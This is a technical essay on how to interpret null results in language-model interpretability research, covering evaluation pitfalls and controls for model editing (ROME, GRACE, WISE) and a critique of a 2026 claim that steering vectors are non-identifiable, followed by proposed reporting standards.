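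The first scores for Gemma 2 were close to zero, partly because the tokenizer had added an extra token to each answer and the script was reading the wrong logits. After fixing this, Suresh and Hariharan found that editing raised efficacy from 12.8% to 45.3% and lowered specificity from 86.1% to 55.2%. Both scores ended near 50%, which suggests that the edits damaged the model rather than leaving it unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies after each feed-forward block, but they didn't test this.

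### How the evaluation changes the result

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats locality, also called specificity, as invalid when few edits succeed. If no edits take effect, they do no damage, and locality is automatically 100%.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, to make 1,000 sequential edits to each of three models. Locality was perfect in all three, but the edited models answered only 1.5% to 2.2% of the edited questions correctly. Locality averaged 21.3% across all the methods they tested. Without GRACE, the average would be between 3% and 5%, depending on the model.

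Yang and colleagues also examined how researchers measure the success of edits. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used editing methods to correct each model's wrong answers. The average success rate for single edits was about 96% with the usual evaluation and about 39% with one closer to ordinary use.

The usual evaluation is easier in four ways. It prompts the model with the question used for the edit and no instructions. It uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct earlier ones. It gives partial credit for each matching token. And it cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one.

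Teacher forcing and partial credit inflate scores most for long answers. If a model predicts each token of a three-token answer correctly 80% of the time, given the right earlier tokens, its average score is 80%. But if errors are independent, it produces the whole answer only $0.8^3\approx51\%$ of the time.

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-3 8B on 3,000 questions as they changed these settings. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE is another method that stores edits in added memory.

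| Evaluation | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Add task instructions | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Stop supplying correct tokens | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Let a language model judge the whole answer | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME and GRACE seem equally good under the usual evaluation, but this null result occurs because both methods score at the ceiling. The stricter evaluation separates them by 56 points. How much each change to the evaluation lowers a score depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's score by 23 points in this comparison, but by 48 points on bare questions.

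The last row may also reflect behavior that the edit didn't cause. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added repetitions or false statements, but some models without chat training do this even when unedited. A researcher could check by testing the unedited model in the same way on questions it answers correctly.

Errors in the evaluation can also hide damage. Suresh and Hariharan scored text from Llama-3 8B for consistency with reference texts and got 3.55 before editing and 3.44 after 2,000 edits, so the edits seemed to have no effect. But Fang and colleagues had reported 24.14 for the unedited model. The program that generated the text had a fault that could misalign the stored keys and values of longer prompts. Replacing the program brought the unedited model's score closer to the published one, but the edited model's score stayed low and its text remained incoherent. Suresh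 and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the edits or another fault caused this. The original scores, however, were similar only because both were near the bottom of the scale.

### Controls for an edit with no effect

A null result in model editing should be paired with a successful edit at the same site. For GPT-J, this could be a standard ROME edit at layer 6, made with the same script and scored the same way, because its expected rewrite score is about 99%. Where no standard method works, researchers can train an intervention at the site, as Wang and Veitch did. If the trained intervention succeeds and ROME fails, then editing the site can produce the new answer, and the null result applies only to ROME. The unedited model should also prefer true answers to false ones, a basic test that Phi-3 failed.

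A claim of no side effects needs a different positive control: an edit known to cause damage. Ordinary fine-tuning would work, because it nearly halved GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score. If the chosen metric barely detects that damage, as with zsRE specificity, it can't support a claim that another edit is harmless. If the metric does detect it, an equivalence test can show whether any damage from the other edit is small enough to ignore.

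The next control is a random edit of equal norm, which serves the same purpose as the shuffled disturbances in MambaVision. The obvious version, a random matrix with the same norm as the update, is usually too weak. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 coordinates, and a random matrix spreads its effect over all of them, so its effect on the output for the edited subject could be as little as $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}=1/128$ of the real edit's.

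A better version keeps the part of ROME's update that responds to the subject and replaces only what it writes. If $\Lambda'$ is a random vector of the same length as $\Lambda$, the control is

$$\hat W'=W+\Lambda'\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The random update $\Lambda'(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ has the same norm as the real one. For any key $k$, it changes the matrix's output by the same amount as the real edit, but in a random direction. If the real edit raises the probability of the new answer no more than several such controls do, it has no specific effect on that answer. If the real edit and the controls do similar damage to other facts, the damage comes from the size of the change. For AlphaEdit, the researcher should also multiply the random update by $P$, then compare it with the real edit on facts outside the preserved sample.

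Since rounding can erase an edit, the researcher should confirm that the saved weights changed. For ROME, if $D$ is the saved matrix minus the original, $Dk_*$ should be close to $v_*-Wk_*$. During a series of edits, the researcher should repeat this check and the behavioural test at each stage. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits, the first batch initially worked well but deteriorated as they added the others. Testing only at the end would have made those edits look as if they had never worked.

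## The checks in order, applied to a claim about steering vectors

The checks for a null result work best in a fixed order, because a failure at one step can make the later steps worthless. For example, a narrow confidence interval around zero is no use if the script never changed the model. The order in the table also runs roughly from least to most compute. An algebraic argument needs no runs of the model, reading back a tensor needs one, and joint interventions can take thousands.

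| Check | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the running model receive the intervention? | No claim about the model is possible | This change left this readout as it was |
| Can the intervention affect this readout at all? | The readout is invariant, which is a fact about the design and not about what the part does | The experiment could have found an effect |
| Do the test inputs engage the part? | The part's role on other inputs is unknown | The result applies to inputs like these |
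| Does a positive control of similar size register? | The result is inconclusive | The pipeline can detect effects of about that size |
| Does the confidence interval lie inside the margin? | Effects up to the end of the interval remain possible | Changing this part alone has no effect as large as the margin |
| Does the effect stay inside the margin when likely backups are ablated too? | The part has a role that other parts can cover | The part has no effect as large as the margin, alone or without the backups tested |

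Each claim in the right-hand column also requires a "yes" in every row above it.

### Why an exact zero is ambiguous

Suppose a script adds the same vector to every key in one GPT-2 attention head, and the logits don't change. If the hook works, softmax cancels the addition. If the hook is broken, the experiment compares the original model with itself. In exact arithmetic, both explanations predict a zero with certainty, so

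$$\frac{P(\text{zero}\mid\text{invariance})}{P(\text{zero}\mid\text{broken hook})}=\frac{1}{1}=1$$

The result is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative odds. Testing another 10,000 prompts wouldn't change them either, because each of those results would also be equally likely under both.

The researcher can tell the two explanations apart by reading the keys from the running model, because the keys change only if the hook works. The researcher can also add the vector to the first key alone, which breaks the invariance, so a working hook should now change the logits.

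An exact zero can occur even when the hook works and the intervention has an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a language model that explains an answer reuses the information that led to it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then found a direction in the activations that tracked which option the cue named, removed that direction, and measured the effect on the explanation.

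With greedy decoding, the text of the explanation hardly ever changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect on the text was exactly zero in 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons. But removing the direction shifted next-token probabilities, and the shift was 0.28% as large as the one from changing the cue itself (95% interval 0.22% to 0.35%). Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a zero in the text as a limit of the readout, not as evidence of equivalence. One deliberately large edit confirmed that the hook could change the text, but that doesn't show that edits of the usual size could.

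### What a failed test permits

The 0.28% effect was larger than that of random directions with the same covariance as the activations. However, a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it may have had nothing to do with the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanation's use of the cue is "not established". Another direction, a nonlinear code or an untested component could still carry the cue's influence.

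A positive conclusion has to meet more conditions. The effect must exceed that of the control, the two edits must be similar in size, and the experiment must vary only the factor that the claim is about. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, one type of intervention had a larger effect along the cue direction than along the control directions. But the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the random one. All three directions were unit vectors, but the activations varied by different amounts along them. The larger effect could therefore be due to the size of the edit.

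The rule allows some negative claims. Eftekharizadeh counts a control's effect as practically zero if its interval lies within ±10% of the effect of changing the cue. The paper doesn't apply that margin to the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B, but doing so would support the bounded claim that removing this direction at this site has less than a tenth of the effect of changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh also decided in advance what order to read the results in. If the main direction has no clear effect, the ratio of the control's effect to the main direction's effect isn't meaningful, because the denominator is close to zero. A similar ratio is central to a recent claim about steering vectors.

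### The null-space argument

Researchers often treat a steering vector as the model's own representation of a trait such as politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one such vector. To first order, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations at one layer changes the logits on prompt $x$ by $\alpha J(x)v$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to those activations. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)v_0=0$, then

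$$J(x)(v+v_0)=J(x)v$$

and $v+v_0$ has the same first-order effect as $v$. The vectors that $J(x)$ maps to zero form its null space.

According to their proposition, when a researcher can read and change the activations at a single layer, every steering vector has infinitely many observational equivalents that are not multiples of it. They assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different degrees of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that $J(x)$ has a rank of at least one, so that steering can have an effect.

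These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable $v_0$ exists, because they set a minimum for the rank of $J(x)$ and the argument needs a maximum. With 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates in the residual stream, the rank can be 4,000, and then only the zero vector has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that their proof needs at least one null direction. They expect many, because other research has found that networks are sensitive mainly to a few directions.

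But a direction with a small effect is different from one with no effect. Their "effective rank" ignores singular values below a threshold, such as a ten-thousandth of the largest. Directions below the threshold would be practically non-identifiable, but stronger steering might reveal their effects. The vector $v_0$ also has to lie in the null space for every prompt. Their definition of equivalence requires equal outputs at every steering strength, which a first-order match doesn't ensure.

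GPT-2 does satisfy the conclusion exactly, because its LayerNorms remove any constant added to every coordinate of a steering vector. The two models that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested use RMSNorm, which doesn't remove such a constant.

They also argue from changes of basis. If someone multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the vector $Av$ has the same effect in the new network as $v$ had in the old one. As they point out, the change of basis requires changing the weights, so it doesn't make $v$ and $Av$ equivalent in a given model.

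### The experiment

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 12 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16, on formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and averaged the difference in activations to get a steering vector $v$. They then drew random vectors and removed the part of each that pointed along $v$, leaving $v_\perp$. For 100 new prompts, they generated ten texts with each steering vector. They scored each text for the trait from 0 to 1, using a formula based on marker words, sentence length and style.

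The table shows their results for ten random vectors. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model and trait | Cohen's $d$ between $v$ and $v+v_\perp$ | Correlation of scores | Result for $v_\perp$ alone, relative to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
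| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The average $d$ was 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama. With five random vectors instead of ten, the last column ranged from 95.6% to 101.5%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath correctly predicted a $d$ below 0.2, but they also predicted a high correlation, and the correlations were low. The low correlations are hard to interpret because sampled texts vary even with the same steering vector. Scoring two batches of texts, both generated with $v$, would show how high the correlation could have been.

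### A random vector that scores like the trait vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath read the last column as evidence that random orthogonal vectors steer nearly as well as the trait vector. But if $v_\perp$ were in the null space, as the null-space argument requires, adding it alone would do nothing, and the texts would score the same as unsteered ones.

The next table uses invented scores to show what three explanations predict.

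| Steering | $v_\perp$ has no effect, $v$ works | The score doesn't register steering | Any vector of this size raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $v_\perp$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $v+v_\perp$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $v_\perp$ relative to $v$ | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The reported figures of about 100% fit the last two explanations but not the null-space one. Comparing the score under $v$ with the unsteered score would distinguish between the last two.

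Venkatesh and Kurapath call the quantity in the last column of their results "efficacy" and mention a comparison with baseline texts, so it could be a ratio of changes from the unsteered score. In that case, random directions would make text as formal, polite or funny as vectors built to do so, which would suggest a general disturbance. But ratios this close to 100% look more like ratios of raw scores. If an unsteered text and a text steered with $v_\perp$ both scored 0.88, and a text steered with $v$ scored 0.90, the ratio of raw scores would be 98% even though $v_\perp$ had no effect.

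The formality scores were probably near their ceiling. In a test at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the scores for $v$ and $v+v_\perp$ never differed by more than about 0.022, which Venkatesh and Kurapath describe as a deviation of less than 2.5%. Since 0.022 is 2.5% of 0.88, the scores were around 0.9 out of 1. The useful comparison in that test is between strength 0 and strength 1 for $v$.

We can't safely assume that a trait vector works. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found a positive average effect for all seven of the prompt types it used to build vectors, but the effect varied widely between samples and often went the wrong way. The study of orthogonal vectors therefore stops at the positive control. Until someone shows that $v$ moves the text score, the small values of $d$ could mean either that the vectors are equivalent or that the score is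 insensitive.

### How large the addition was, and where it pointed

A vector can be orthogonal to $v$ without being in the null space. Suppose the outputs depend only on the first two of three coordinates, and $v=(1,0,0)$. Both $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are orthogonal to $v$, but only adding $(0,0,1)$ leaves the outputs unchanged. A vector has to satisfy one equation to be orthogonal to $v$, but as many independent equations as the rank of the Jacobian to be in the null space.

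Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't measure the null space, but they estimate that it contains 20% to 25% of a random vector's squared length. That leaves 75% to 80% outside, so the part of the vector outside the null space is almost 90% as long as the whole. They suggest that this part scatters its effects over many tokens and so doesn't change the meaning of the text. That is plausible, but it would mean that the output does change and the text score fails to detect it.

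The size of the addition is also unclear. According to the description of the method, they scaled $v_\perp$ so that the sum was about as long as $v$. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\lVert v+v_\perp\rVert^2=\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2$$

so the sum can stay about as long as $v$ only if the addition is small or if someone rescales the sum afterwards. If the sum is 1% longer than $v$, the addition is only $\sqrt{1.01^2-1}\approx0.14$ times as long as $v$. Elsewhere the paper gives $v_\perp$ the same length as $v$, which would make the sum 41% longer, and in another place a length of one. Even after rescaling, an equal-length addition would leave 71% of $v$ in place. Similar scores for $v$ and $v+v_\perp$ are therefore unsurprising.

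### The logit test

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared logits, which avoids the problems of the text score. If $\ell(u)$ is the vector of next-token logits when steering with $u$, their ratio is

$$R=\frac{\lVert\ell(v)-\ell(v+v_\perp)\rVert}{\lVert\ell(v)-\ell(v_{\text{rand}})\rVert}$$

where $v_\perp$ and the random vector $v_{\text{rand}}$ are as long as $v$. The ratios were 0.90, 0.76 and 0.75 for Qwen, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.65 for Llama. Because all six are below 1, they conclude that orthogonal additions preserve the output better than random directions do.

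The following arithmetic is not in their paper. The numerator compares steering vectors that differ by $v_\perp$, so they are one length of $v$ apart. The denominator compares $v$ with a different vector of the same length. In thousands of dimensions, the two are nearly perpendicular, so they are about $\sqrt2$ lengths apart. If the logits responded equally to every direction, with no null space at all, the ratio would be

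$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

The six reported ratios average 0.70. They vary enough that the close match could be partly luck, but one would expect ratios below 1 from the distances alone.

The ratios are also evidence against $v_\perp$ lying in the null space, because $R$ would then be close to zero. Suppose the vectors affect the logits linearly, and the effects of $v$ and the random vectors are perpendicular. Then $v_\perp$ moved the logits $R/\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times as far as $v$ did. This factor ranges from 0.56 for Llama's formality vector to 2.1 for Qwen's humour vector. These figures are rough, but they suggest that random vectors affected the logits about as strongly as the trait vectors did.

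The most likely next token was the same under $v$ and $v+v_\perp$ in 81% to 96% of cases. Some tokens changed, which shows that the software applied the additions in this test. Whether 81% to 96% is high depends on how often the unsteered model has the same most likely token as the model steered with $v$.

### Bounds, and results on other prompts

A Cohen's $d$ of 0.10 is below 0.2, but an equivalence test also depends on the uncertainty of the estimate. If all 1,000 texts for each vector count as independent, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/1000}=0.045$, and the 90% interval extends 0.07 on each side of the estimate, which fits within a margin of 0.2. If the 100 prompts are the independent units, the interval extends 0.23 on each side, which is too wide to fit. The precision depends on how similar the ten texts for each prompt are.

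Venkatesh and Kurapath then repeated the comparison on four kinds of prompt, including emails, legal topics and ethical dilemmas. The values of $d$ in these 24 conditions ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, all above their criterion of 0.2. They still describe the vectors as largely equivalent, arguing that most of the effects are small. They report an average of 0.35, with 88% of the values below 0.5, but the values in their table average 0.37, and 17 of the 24 (71%) are below 0.5. Even for ordinary prompts, the values ranged from 0.22 to 0.44, well above those in the main experiment.

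### The experiment that would decide

Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they tested only two models, at middle layers, on three traits, and that they used word-based scores instead of human judgements or full output distributions. They call this a conservative test. A coarse score is conservative for a claim that two vectors differ, but it makes it easier to support a claim that they are equivalent.

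The paper also includes no tests of whether additional constraints could make steering vectors identifiable. The abstract of the earlier version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, names statistical independence and sparsity as relevant assumptions, but the later version leaves experiments on them to future work.

A decisive experiment would look for null directions instead of drawing vectors at random. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the sum of $J(x)^{\top}J(x)$ over many prompts is a matrix with about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store and analyse. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the directions that affect the logits least. The researcher would build $v_0$ from these, scale it to the length of $v$, and run the model without steering and with $v$, $v_0$ and $v+v_0$, leaving the sum unscaled. For comparison,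 the researcher would also steer with $v$ plus a random vector of the same length.

If the null-space argument holds, adding $v_0$ alone should leave the logits unchanged, and $v+v_0$ should give the same logits as $v$, within a margin set in advance. This should be true on new prompts and at several strengths. The random vector should change the logits. If even the flattest direction clearly changes them, the equivalence is at best approximate. The text score would be worth reporting only if $v$ raises it well above the unsteered level.

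By Eftekharizadeh's standard, the non-identifiability of steering vectors in these two models is "not established". The problems with the existing experiment don't show that the vectors are identifiable, either.

### What papers should report

Two position papers from 2026 propose reporting standards that would make such problems easier to see. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the class of interventions that the claim covers, and the equivalence class (the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish). In their steering example, the evidence shows that the output changes with the strength of the vector. The usual claim, that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses, requires more evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of text.

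They also suggest that steering may require identifying only the right subspace for a concept, while editing knowledge requires identifying individual elements. Non-unique steering vectors would therefore be a bigger problem for someone interpreting the model than for someone who only wants to control it.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers that make causal claims to follow five rules:

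- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
- Name the strategy that identifies the causal effect.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section.
- For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

In one of their examples, ablating a neuron or a small subspace has no effect. The concept may be absent, or the model may represent it across many components. Concluding that the concept is absent assumes that it is local and that the ablation removed all of it.

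Lin and Liu first audited ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some assumptions. Five used a measure such as an ablation effect as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers relied on such a measure, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers (Cohen's kappa 0.26).

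The count of zero out of 30 is itself a weak null result, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details and couldn't have found a section in the main text. The smaller audit covered the main texts, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample, so it can't show how common the omission is.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They ranked claims and methods on three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language that could imply a higher level than the method supports. Excluding definite articles and other conventional wording lowers this to 47.0%.

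Language models made most of these judgements, and the rate varied from 34% to 66% across models. Humans checked 43 claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. The rate also depends on how common words are classified. The coding rules place "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues recommend to authors treats it as a claim of association. They say that the figures measure how readers could misread the claims, and that the findings behind the claims may be sound.

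Some researchers object that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science and that success on practical tasks is enough. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in use. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that avoid causal language. They also consider the objections that formal disclosure is premature and that it could become boilerplate. Boilerplate is a real risk for null results, because a sentence assuming that an ablation was complete is easy to write, though the measured effect of a positive control is much harder to turn into boilerplate.

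A report can meet these standards for a null result in a few sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "We added a random vector at layer 16, orthogonal to the formality vector and of the same length. On 1,000 new prompts, it changed the formality score by 0.01 (90% interval −0.01 to 0.03, margin 0.05). The formality vector raised the same score from 0.50 to 0.80. We confirmed both additions in activations saved from the running model. The null result covers only this score, at one layer and one strength. The random vector did change the logits."
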